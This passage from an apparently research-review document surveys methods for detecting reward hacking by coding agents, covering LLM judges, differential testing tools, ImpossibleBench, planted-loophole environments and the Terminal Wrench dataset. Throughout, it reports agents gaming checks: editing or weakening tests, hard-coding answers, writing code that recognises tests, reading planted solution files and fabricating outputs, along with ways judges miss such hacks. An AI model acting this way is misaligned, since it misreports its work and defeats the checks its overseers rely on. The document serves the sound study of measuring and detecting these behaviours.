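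Cursor has an interest in these findings, since its post recommends private benchmarks and names Cursor's own, but the largest drop it reports is for its own model. More seriously, the post doesn't compare the auditor's labels with human ones. The drop in scores is independent evidence that lookups mattered, but the exact figure of 63% depends on the auditor's accuracy, which people outside Cursor can't judge from the post.

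### When the judges disagree

Using several judges helps only if someone decides what to do when they disagree. Yan and Kjolstad (2026) faced this problem in *TensorBench*, where agents extend a numerical software library and write their own tests for the new feature. A run passes if the agent's tests and the existing tests all pass, so an agent can make passing easier by writing tests that check nothing.

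Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 examined all 1,393 runs for tests that ignored the requested feature, weakened versions of old tests, empty edits and tests that pass regardless of the code. They read the code changes and tests but not the rest of the transcript, and each rated the run clean, minor or adversarial. Two of the seven agents used the same model as one of the judges, so the other judge decided those runs alone. For the remaining five agents, both judges had to agree, and runs they disagreed on went to a "needs review" group.

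Agreement was weak, with a κ of 0.37. Yan and Kjolstad calculate their rates only from runs with a verdict, leaving out 220 of the 995 runs by those five agents. Counting the missing runs as all clean or all adversarial gives the limits within which the true rate under this rule must lie:

| Agent | Runs with an agreed verdict (of 199) | Reported adversarial rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
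| Qwen3 | 141 | 17.0% | 12–41% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 112 | 5.4% | 3–47% |
| Claude 4.6 | 138 | 0.7% | 1–31% |
| Codex 5.4 | 196 | 0.5% | 1–2% |
| Codex 5.3 | 188 | 0% | 0–6% |

The upper limits are pessimistic because many of the disagreements were probably between "clean" and "minor". Even so, the comparison between Gemini and Qwen3 depends on runs whose disagreements nobody resolved. When no person settles them, an agreement rule removes the hardest cases from the count.

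High agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On TRACE, the three best models agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs (90.1%). Yet the best of them scored only 45% on single transcripts, so most of their misses were the same.

### Intent and missing reasoning

Words like "cheating" imply that the agent knew it was breaking a rule, but often there was no clear rule to break. When CAISI reviewed its own prompts, it found that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench it had made the opposite mistake. It forbade agents to look up any further details of the flaw, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. A judge applying the written rules would have cleared the Cybench lookups and might have flagged the source code downloads.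 After CAISI rewrote the rules, its reviewers produced fewer false positives.

Intent hardly matters for correcting a score. In a capture-the-flag task, a copied flag isn't evidence of hacking skill, whatever the agent believed about the rules. Intent does matter for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, but a judge's opinion about intent is weak evidence. TensorBench's prompt avoids the problem by forbidding judges to speculate about what the agent wanted and requiring them to quote a line from the code or tests for every problem they report. That seems a sensible default for any rubric.

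The agent's reasoning could sometimes show whether it hacked the reward, but the transcript may not include it. CAISI says its reviewers receive messages, tool calls and replies, and does not mention hidden reasoning. An agent that remembers a published fix from its training data is especially hard to catch. It never searches for the fix, so its transcript can look like that of an agent that worked out the answer.

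More text can also mislead a judge. Judges on TRACE trusted agents that explained their shortcuts politely, and a model's written reasoning could persuade a judge in the same way. To reduce this risk, the judge could assess the actions and final result before reading the agent's explanations.

### Perturbing the output instead

Another approach is to test the score without considering the agent's motives. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes making controlled changes to what the evaluator grades. Some affect only features that should not matter, such as formatting, and others affect the content. If a gain in score comes from the formatting, the agent has been exploiting the evaluator.

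Suppose an LLM judge used to give an agent's written reports 6 out of 10 and now gives them 8. To test whether the reports improved, a researcher can remove the headings and bold type from the new ones, check that the meaning is unchanged, and have the judge score them again. If the score returns to 6, the improvement was in the presentation, but if it stays at 8, the reports probably did get better. The method requires an evaluator that can grade the altered output, but not a record of the agent's reasoning.

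The evidence for its accuracy is confusing. The paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used six separate detectors on classical reinforcement-learning agents, such as programs that play Atari games. One of them learned which actions normally follow which, and flagged an episode if its actions were too surprising. It measured surprise by perplexity,

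PPL = 2^(−(1/*N*) Σ_i log₂ P(*a_i* | *a*_(i−2), *a*_(i−1)))

where *N* is the number of actions and P is the learned probability of each action given the two before it. If every action had probability 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if every action had probability 1/8, it would be 8. The detector flagged episodes more than two standard deviations above the mean.

This is anomaly detection again, without a language model, and it needs enough normal episodes to learn from. Another detector compared the reward with the agent's true performance, which evaluators of coding and web agents usually don't have.

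Shihab and colleagues reported 78.4% precision for the six detectors together on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The revised paper reports the same precision on the same number of episodes for a different method, the stress test. Two methods are unlikely to have the same precision to one decimal place, so the figure is poor evidence for either until someone repeats the experiment.

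## Finding wrong passes by running new tests

Some wrong passes, such as the half-repair of `split_bill`, leave no trace in the trajectory. But anyone can run the agent's program on 101 cents and see that a cent is missing.

Reading a patch (an edit to the code) may not reveal that it is wrong, even when the reader has a correct patch for comparison. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error saying that they were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, while the developers corrected the check itself. Comparing the two patches did not show whether the agent's was wrong, and Wang and colleagues had to look up how two helper functions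 worked. A short test shows the fault directly by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The developers' version raises an error, and the agent's does not.

### Comparing a submission with the reference solution

Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, cite a 1998 paper by McKeeman for the technique and define the comparison carefully. Someone first fixes a set *D* of admissible inputs and a rule *O* for which effects count, such as return values, errors and changes to files. Leaving aside their assumptions about outside services and time limits, a submission *S* is equivalent to a reference solution *G* if

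*O*(*S*(*x*)) = *O*(*G*(*x*)) for every *x* in *D*.

One input on which the two differ disproves equivalence, but agreement proves it only if the tested inputs cover all of *D*.

Suppose three runs of the billing task all pass its two official tests:

| Version | 100 cents, 3 people | 101 cents, 3 people | 100 cents, 0 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 34, 33 | Error |
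| Run A adds a single cent to the top share | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 33, 33 | Error |
| Run B adds all leftover cents to the top share | 34, 33, 33 | 35, 33, 33 | Error |
| Run C copies the reference's method but returns an empty list for no people | 34, 33, 33 | 34, 34, 33 | Empty list |

All three differ from the reference solution, but only run A is clearly wrong, because the instruction requires the shares to add up to the total. The instruction doesn't mention bills with nobody to pay them, so run C doesn't have to match the reference's error message. Run B is harder to classify because its shares add up as instructed, but most people would expect a bill-splitting function to keep the shares within a cent of each other.

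Comparing the text of the code would be a worse test, because a correct patch can differ from the developers' own. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed syntactically from the developers' patches.

### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, that searches for such differences in SWE-bench submissions. It works in four steps:

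1. Run the project's tests on both versions and record which functions call the changed code. Select up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
2. Give a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask it for a test that passes on one version and fails on the other.
3. Send faulty tests back to the model for repair, at most twice.
4. Run each remaining test 20 times on both versions. Keep it only if it passes all 20 times on one version and fails at least once on the other, which removes most tests that fail at random.

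The researchers applied it to 877 accepted patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and it found a difference in 260 (29.6%). Kachroo and colleagues later found differences in 94 of 331 accepted patches (28.4%). Their tool has two language models each predict the output of one program without seeing the other, so it can compare programs even when the code cannot run. Running the code confirmed 94 of the 109 differences the tool predicted.

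Wang and colleagues then took 77 of their 260 patches and compared each with the issue, the reference solution and the test results:

| Judgement | Patches | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | The patch broke something else (11) or fixed only some of the cases (6) |
| Correct | 4 | The reference contained an unrelated change, or the test used an input with no defined result |
| Undecidable | 51 | The issue did not specify the behaviour that differed |

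One undecidable patch was for a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that happened when a user saved a figure to a file for later loading. The agent's patch removed the figure's link to its drawing surface on saving and left that link empty after loading, while the developers' patch kept it available. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so there was no way to tell whether the agent's patch did enough.

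Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of accepted patches were wrong, based on the 22 incorrect patches and some others that PatchDiff had missed but the projects' own tests caught. If all the undecidable patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. One researcher made the judgements and consulted a second on unclear cases, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

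Finding some of these errors required no new tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, 68 of the 877 accepted patches (7.8%) failed.

Differences can also come from an agent doing more than the developers did. In the sample of 77, extra changes by the agent caused 21 of the differences and missing changes caused 4. Kachroo and colleagues call added behaviour an "extension candidate" and use the issue's text or a human reviewer to decide whether it is welcome. The verifier in *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, requires a patch to remove the vulnerability and match the reference solution's behaviour on harmless inputs. This can catch repairs that break the program, but it will reject sound ones if the harmless inputs include cases where the task doesn't specify the behaviour.

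### Witness tests

In PatchDiff, a person has to decide whether each difference matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to automate that decision by deriving tests from the instruction and using the reference solution only to check them. They write *B*(*X*) for the set of behaviours that *X* determines and assume that

*B*(*T*₀) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*)

where *T*₀ is the official tests, *P* is the instruction (the prompt) and *G* is the reference solution. The tests check part of what the instruction requires, and the reference does everything the instruction requires plus some incidental things. An accepted run can be wrong only in the gap between *B*(*T*₀) and *B*(*P*). Differences in the gap between *B*(*P*) and *B*(*G*) are not errors.

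A witness test against a run has to meet three conditions:

- It checks something that the instruction requires, explicitly or by implication.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The run's submission fails it.

Applied to the billing runs, four candidate tests have different fates:

| Candidate test | Required by the instruction? | Reference solution | Runs that fail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
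| The shares of 101 cents add up to 101 | Yes, explicitly | Passes | A | Witness against A |
| 101 cents gives 34, 34 and 34 | No | Fails | A, B, C | Discarded, because the test writer miscalculated |
| A bill for no people raises an error | No | Passes | C | Rejected as an incidental choice |
| No two shares differ by more than a cent | Perhaps, by implication | Passes | B | Depends on how readers understand the task |

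When a language model writes the tests, it is essential to run each one on the reference solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write tests to repair weak verifiers, and the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

The billing task breaks the nesting assumption because its official test requires the top share to include the odd cent, which isn't in the instruction. TestJack cannot find the resulting false fails, because it examines only accepted runs. It can also miss wrong passes if the reference solution doesn't fully follow the instruction. If the developers' version of `split_bill` lost a cent on refunds, a correct test for refunds would fail on it. TestJack would then discard the test, and accepted runs with the same fault would still count as passes.

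### Auditing one run

TestJack gives the work to an audit agent, which runs on GPT-5.5 inside the benchmark's own container. The agent follows five steps:

1. It makes three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Official tests that pass on the unrepaired copy say nothing about whether the agent solved the task.
2. It breaks the instruction into separate requirements and records whether the official tests cover each one and whether the submission implements it.
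3. It looks for weak points in the submission. These include new code that the official tests never execute and signs of reward hacking such as hard-coded answers. It also makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether the official tests notice them.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that fails on the submission and passes on the reference solution.
5. It reports a verdict, and for each fault the cause, the part of the instruction that the submission violates, and the reason the official tests missed it.

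A reviewer agent then judges the new tests. It treats the instruction as the only source of requirements for the program and may not infer others from the reference solution. It rejects a test that depends on private helper functions, exact error messages or the order of results, unless the instruction or the project's established public behaviour requires them. If the submission fails at least one test that the reviewer accepted, TestJack counts the run as refuted.

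This procedure can catch a bad submission without showing whether the agent meant to cheat. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent had to write a library catalogue function that moves readers' notes from one book record to another, keeps every note when the destination already has one, and reports how many notes it could not move. The official test contained only one conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that always reports one failure and abandons the whole move. TestJack's tests used several conflicts and mixed notes that could move with notes that could not. Yao and colleagues point out that the instruction's example mentions "one failure", so the fixed number alone doesn't prove deliberate gaming.

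### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Run B is difficult to review because a reader may reasonably miss a requirement that is only implied, and the fault then lies in the instruction. Yao and colleagues use the agents' runs to estimate what a reader can infer. A model *skips* a requirement if most of its accepted runs on the task fail the test for it. If the instruction doesn't state the requirement and more than half of the models skip it, TestJack treats the instruction as the problem and does not refute the runs. Run B would therefore keep its pass if five of six models gave all the leftover cents to one person, but lose it if only one did.

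The rule seems right for a task about a text display that scrolls to follow new entries. The instruction introduces a flag for whether the display is "following the end", but doesn't define it when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, while all 30 accepted runs set it to true, which is an equally sensible reading.

Elsewhere the rule may excuse real mistakes, because models can misread a task in the same way, and training on test results doesn't reward them for implementing behaviour that tests don't check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The rule also needs runs from several models, but "most models" means only one model for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where all the runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, two per task.

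### What TestJack found

Yao and colleagues collected 8,862 runs by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five coding benchmarks. The official verifiers had accepted 4,487, and TestJack refuted 1,545 of those (34.4%). Counting the refuted runs as failures lowers the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Accepted runs | Refuted | Pass rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (113 original programming tasks) | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
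| SkillsBench (13 coding tasks) | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 long tasks) | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |

DeepSWE supplies 80% of the refutations, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. Its high rate is surprising because the task writers wrote its tests by hand to accept any correct implementation, rather than reusing tests from old bug fixes. The low rate for SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to the model tested, since the benchmarks did not all use the same models.

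In one of the clearest refutations, the SWE-bench Pro task was to make a music server record each album's image files in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that uses the column but never creates it. The submission passed because the only graded test checked that scanning a folder collects the names of its images, which doesn't involve the database. TestJack's test set up a database in the normal way and found that the column was missing. The project's existing tests also fail on the submission, with an error about the column, but the benchmark does not run them. Wang and colleagues had found the same kind of gap in SWE-bench Verified.

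### Reusing one run's tests on the others

A full audit is expensive. The costs that Yao and colleagues report for three of the benchmarks imply about $9 per accepted run, compared with 33p for the UK institute's LLM judge to check one run for one statement. They therefore built a cheaper variant, which relies on the fact that agents often make the same mistake:

1. Before examining any run, an agent writes tests for requirements that the official tests leave unchecked, and keeps those that the reference solution passes.
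2. TestJack runs these tests on every accepted run and refutes the runs that fail.
3. It picks one surviving run at random and audits it fully.
4. It replays any witness tests from that audit on all the other survivors, and again refutes the runs that fail.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its budget, which was three audits per task in the experiment.

One DeepSWE task required a new way to store cookies in `httpx`, a Python library for web requests. The official tests accepted 42 runs. The tests written in advance refuted 11 of them, mostly because the new store crashed when a user supplied it for a single request. Three audits then produced four more tests, which refuted another 13. One of these tests refuted runs that sent secure cookies over a second type of encrypted connection, although the instruction allowed them only over HTTPS. The remaining 18 runs kept their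 passes.

On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon together, the cheaper variant recovered 72.4% of the refutations at 15.4% of the cost. The tests written in advance alone recovered 13.4%. SWE-ABS, an earlier method that strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any submission, recovered 9.9%. Yao and colleagues conclude that most faults depend on how a particular agent implemented the task.

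The 72.4% is only about 9 percentage points better than chance. The cheaper variant refuted 1,863 of the 2,931 accepted runs on these benchmarks (63.6%), so refuting the same number at random would have recovered about 63.6% of the full audit's refutations. Its precision was 49.2%, compared with about 43% for random choice. Cohen's κ between the two versions of TestJack is about 0.15, barely better than chance.

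So at least one version must be making many mistakes. If every shared test is valid, the full audit missed about 950 wrong runs, and roughly three quarters of the accepted runs on these benchmarks are wrong. If the extra refutations are false alarms, the cheaper variant is unreliable. Yao and colleagues mainly blame underspecified instructions, which they found in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. But TestJack has a rule that is supposed to stop ambiguous requirements from refuting anything, so if they are right, either the rule didn't work well or the counts include tests it should have excluded.

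### Who checks the refutations

People could resolve the disagreement by labelling a sample of the disputed runs, but Yao and colleagues report no human check of the 1,545 refutations. They state that their precision and recall measure agreement with the full audit, not with human labels. Each refutation does come with a test that anyone can rerun, which is better evidence than a judge's opinion. Rerunning the test confirms that the two programs differ, but a language model still judges whether the instruction requires the reference's behaviour.

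That judgement can change the result enormously. Rajan, who also applies the comparison to patches written by an attacker and to training data, checked 1,344 accepted patches from the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches on DeepSWE's public leaderboard:

| Stage of Rajan's check | Patches remaining | Share of the 1,344 |
|---|---|---|
| The patch behaves differently from the reference on a requirement that the instruction states | 542 | 40% |
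| Two language models, working separately, both call the patch wrong | 47 | 3.5% |
| A stricter review by a model confirms the error | 12 | 0.9% |

The 40% is close to TestJack's 43.5%, but Rajan's reviewers dismissed most of the differences they examined. The studies are not directly comparable, since Rajan used a later version of DeepSWE, covered only the 103 tasks not already fixed or excluded, and tested different runs. The 12 confirmed errors are a lower bound, because the strict review was unsure about another 15 patches. Rajan's reviewers were also all language models. The true share of wrong passes on DeepSWE is therefore very uncertain, and better test generation won't narrow the range much, because someone still has to read the instructions and decide which differences matter.

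New tests also require the agent to leave something that testers can run again. A coding agent leaves a program, which they can run on inputs the verifier never tried. A booking agent leaves only a database record, which they can check more thoroughly but can't run on new inputs. New tests also can't catch some wrong passes. For example, if an agent copied the developers' fix from the web, its program behaves exactly like the reference solution, so the evidence of copying can only be in the trajectory.

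## Provoking reward hacking in order to measure it

Nobody could tell how many hacks CAISI's reviewers missed, or which version of TestJack was right, because the true label of each run was unknown. Measuring a detector's recall requires runs known to contain a hack, and measuring its false alarms requires runs known to be clean. Ordinary evaluation logs are a poor source of both, because people have labelled only the hacks they happened to find. Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, hosts 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs for testing LLM judges. The scaffold or the agent cheated in 842 and only 154 are clean, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of 84%.

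Researchers provoke reward hacking by setting tasks that agents can pass only by hacking, by leaving a loophole in the environment and logging every agent that uses it, or by telling agents to cheat and checking the results.

### Tasks that only a hack can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write two kinds of alteration, which would look like this in the billing task:

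- A *one-off* alteration changes one expected value. The test now demands 34, 33 and 34 for a bill of 100 cents, although the instruction requires the shares to add up to the total.
- A *conflicting* alteration keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. The same call must now return both 34, 33, 33 and 34, 33, 34.

The agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. Their instructions told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test. A pass therefore counts as a hack, and the ideal score is 0%.

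For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the reference solution and the unrepaired code failed it. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and left 349 tasks of each kind. They could not run the check on the 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, because those have no reference solutions.

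The check does not guarantee that a task is impossible. If the altered billing test expected 33, 33 and 34, the old code and the developers' fix would both fail it, but an agent that honestly gave the extra cent to the last person would pass. Conflicting alterations are safer, though one of the paper's examples may still be solvable. It requires an error message to match two different names, and pytest, which runs the test, accepts a message that contains both.

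GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of this difference probably comes from the scaffold, because the agents had no tools on LiveCodeBench and so could not edit the tests. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised the test, changed its answer between identical calls, or altered how the programming language compares values.

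Changing the conditions moved the rates a great deal:

| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, LiveCodeBench (conflicting) | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench (conflicting) | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | The average over all models rises from 33% to 38% |
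| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Hidden tests | Almost no cheating succeeds, but agents also solve fewer of the original tasks |
| Read-only tests | Agents can no longer edit tests, but can still write code that recognises them |

In the newest published results, from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks. With rates this high, the benchmark now separates strong models poorly. The figures don't show that newer models cheat more than GPT-5 did, because changing the prompt alone can move a model's cheating rate from 1% to 92%.

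Provoking reward hacking is useful for testing detectors because it produces many runs that almost certainly contain a hack. Zhong and colleagues gave such runs to two LLM judges, which caught 86–89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that a judge missed, the agent was supposed to stop a database program from using outdated option names. The agent's code still preferred an old name, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted the agent's explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

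False alarms were harder to measure. The researchers treated passing runs on the original benchmarks as honest, but agents could edit the tests there too. When the researchers read some of these runs that the judges had flagged, most were real hacks. The share of flagged runs is therefore only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

### Loopholes that record their own use

An impossible task leaves an agent only two outcomes, failing or cheating. Planting a loophole in a solvable task keeps the honest route open, which is closer to ordinary work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this in May with TextArena, a collection of text games. They put each game inside a wrapper program that handles every action the agent takes. The designer lists the possible hacks in advance, and each hack *h* has a rule

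*h*(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the loophole, and 0 otherwise.

The wrapper applies the rules as the game runs, so nobody has to interpret the trajectory afterwards. The agent receives a simulated file system, in which the researchers planted four kinds of loophole. They tested 12 models on 21 games:

| Loophole | What the wrapper logs | Average rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
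| A hidden file containing the answer | Reading it | 12.7% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 34.8% | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| A file whose text goes into the opponent's instructions | Writing to it | 3.8% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Each model played each game in five sets of three rounds. A set counts as hacked if any round contains a hack, so the rate for a single round would be lower. Only five games contain the game-code bug, so each model has about 25 sets with it, and one set changes the hack rate for that bug by about four percentage points.

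Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it in every model the researchers tested but did not eliminate it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less. In series of ten Wordle games with a shared memory, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but much of the effect may arise simply because the model knows where the answer file is after the first hack.

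The Terminal-Bench version, from August, uses 89 tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named `admin` inside the agent's container. File watchers log any read or write there at the moment it happens, and the verifier collects the log after the run. Roth and colleagues ran five agents on every task with five different prompts. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were:

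| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a logged hack |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| There may be a hacking vulnerability, so avoid it | 15.9% |
| There may be an information leak, so avoid exploiting it | 5.7% |
| Do not access files with solutions or tests | 0% |
| Do not read the `admin` folder | 0% |

Roth and colleagues regard the general warning in the second row as the most realistic, since designers cannot forbid a specific loophole before anyone has found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more with that warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%). It still hacked in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade the folder by name.

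They describe all their rates as lower bounds because the watchers monitor only the planted files, and an agent may cheat in some other way. But the rates are lower bounds only if every logged access is a hack, and an agent can trigger the log by accident. In one published run, Gemini's reasoning describes reading a test file by mistake, although it then used what it had seen. A text search through the whole working folder would also open the planted files. The counts rule out such a search in at least 8 of the 30 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol triggered the log without any warning, because all 30 opened a test file but only 22 opened the solution.

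Another problem with the first row of the table is that the paper describes a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the published text of the note only explains what the files are for. An agent with no added warning therefore broke no written rule by reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the full reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The log is reliable evidence that the agent opened the file, but whether this was reward hacking depends on what the agent had been told.

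In both studies, agents used the loopholes more often on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. The results are compatible because a planted answer lets the agent skip difficult work, while on an impossible coding task, Zhong and colleagues suggest, the agent may first have to understand the code well enough to cheat.

A low rate can also mean that the agent never found the loophole:

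P(hack) = P(finds the loophole) × P(uses it, having found it)

An agent that finds half of the loopholes and uses 40% of those cheats at the same 20% rate as one that finds a fifth of them and uses them all. *CheatBench* (2026) measures finding and using separately by planting clues in tasks such as protein design and working out where a photograph was taken. On tasks completed by all eleven agents, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer agents such as GPT-6 Astra, and used fewer of the ones they found. Cheating rates also varied widely between models of similar age. On the full set of photograph tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. A weak model's low cheating rate may therefore reflect poor searching, and its successor could cheat much more often.

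### Three detectors on the same tasks

EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, also lets an agent choose between solving a task and hacking it, but it does not log the hacks automatically. It compares three detectors: tests that the agent never sees, an LLM judge, and a program that notices edits to the test files. Each of these should respond differently to the same behaviour in the billing task:

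| Agent's behaviour | Held-out tests | LLM judge | Edit detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a fixed list for 100 cents | Catch it if they use other totals | Should catch it, since the trick is visible in the code | Misses it |
| Weakens the test | Catch it if the code is still wrong | Should catch it | Catches it |
| Makes an honest half-repair | Fail it, although it is not a hack | Should clear it | Clears it |
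| Updates an obsolete test, as the instruction asked | Clear it | Should clear it if it sees the instruction | Flags it wrongly |

Held-out tests therefore detect wrong solutions, and edit detection catches only one kind of hack. The LLM judge, which did well on EvilGenie's unambiguous cases, is the only one of the three methods that can take into account what the agent was asked to do.

With current models, EvilGenie has the opposite problem from ImpossibleBench, because it elicits too few hacks to measure a detector's recall. Roth and colleagues found that the same four models hacked at most 2% of the time in 100 samples per model. The models also ranked differently from test to test, so no single test of this kind measures a general tendency to cheat. GLM-5.2, for example, used the planted files in Terminal-Bench more than the other three models did, but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

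### Agents told to cheat on real tasks

Planted loopholes show what agents do with weaknesses that researchers chose. To find the weaknesses that benchmarks already have, researchers can order an agent to pass without doing the work. The largest such audit covers five collections of command-line tasks, and three papers describe it:

| Account | Tasks audited | Hackable tasks | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
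|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench* | 1,860 | 331 (17.8%) | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* | 1,968 | 323 (16.4%) | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | 1,860 | 409 (22.0%) | 47 of 89 |

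The three papers almost certainly report versions of one audit. All three used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers and report 3,632 hacks among 4,848 passing runs. The totals of 1,968 and 1,860 tasks also describe the same set, but the larger total counts 108 tasks twice. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, which shares 20 with a third collection. The 16.4% is therefore slightly too low, because it divides a count without duplicates by the total of 1,968, which includes them.

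The rise to 409 is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues report the same 238 hackable tasks as the June account for SETA, the largest collection, but 171 instead of 85 for the other collections. The additional tasks cannot come from the same hack runs, because Bercovich and colleagues place all 3,632 of those runs in 331 tasks. The count may include hacks from earlier runs, but 409 also exceeds the 395 candidates that the earlier runs produced. Until someone publishes the list of additional tasks, 331 of 1,860 is the best-supported figure.

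Bercovich and colleagues describe the procedure most fully:

1. They added a request to look for ways around the verifier to each task's prompt, without showing the agent the verifier's code, and ran more than 40,000 attempts.
2. An LLM judge sorted the attempts, which left 395 tasks with at least one suspected hack.
3. They attacked those tasks again, in 6,289 runs. The judge classified 3,632 as hacks and 1,216 as honest solutions, and the other 1,441 did not pass.
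4. Manual spot checks and automatic classification confirmed 331 tasks.

People checked the first 49 tasks in which the judge had confirmed a hack and found no false positives. Even if these tasks had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

The attackers differed in how often they followed the instruction to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 48% of its passing runs, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most common kind of hack, in 62% of the hack runs, was an implementation that satisfies the tests but does no real work. Other hacks fabricated the expected output, read the answer key or replaced system programs. Many tasks had several independent weaknesses, so fixing one would have left the others exploitable.

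### What the Terminal Wrench runs can teach a detector

The released dataset, Terminal Wrench, pairs the hack runs with 2,352 honest passes by agents that nobody had told to cheat. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest run, and the share of hacks caught at a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs:

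| Version of the hack runs | AUC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| All of the agent's commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The first two rows probably overstate the judge's performance. In the original runs, the first message contains the instruction to cheat, and Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) found in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that a simple word-counting classifier reaches an AUC of about 0.97 from the first two actions alone. They also flagged 34.3% of the rewritten runs as still referring to the instruction to cheat, though the true share may be lower because their filter was designed to remove too much rather than miss a leak. The last row is the safest guide to how well a judge performs when it sees only the agent's actions.

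Even an 82% detection rate would not be enough in ordinary use, where hacks are rarer than in this dataset. Suppose 2% of passing runs are hacks and a detector wrongly flags 5% of legitimate runs. If it catches 82% of the hacks, about one in four of its flags is correct, and if it catches 44%, about one in seven is.

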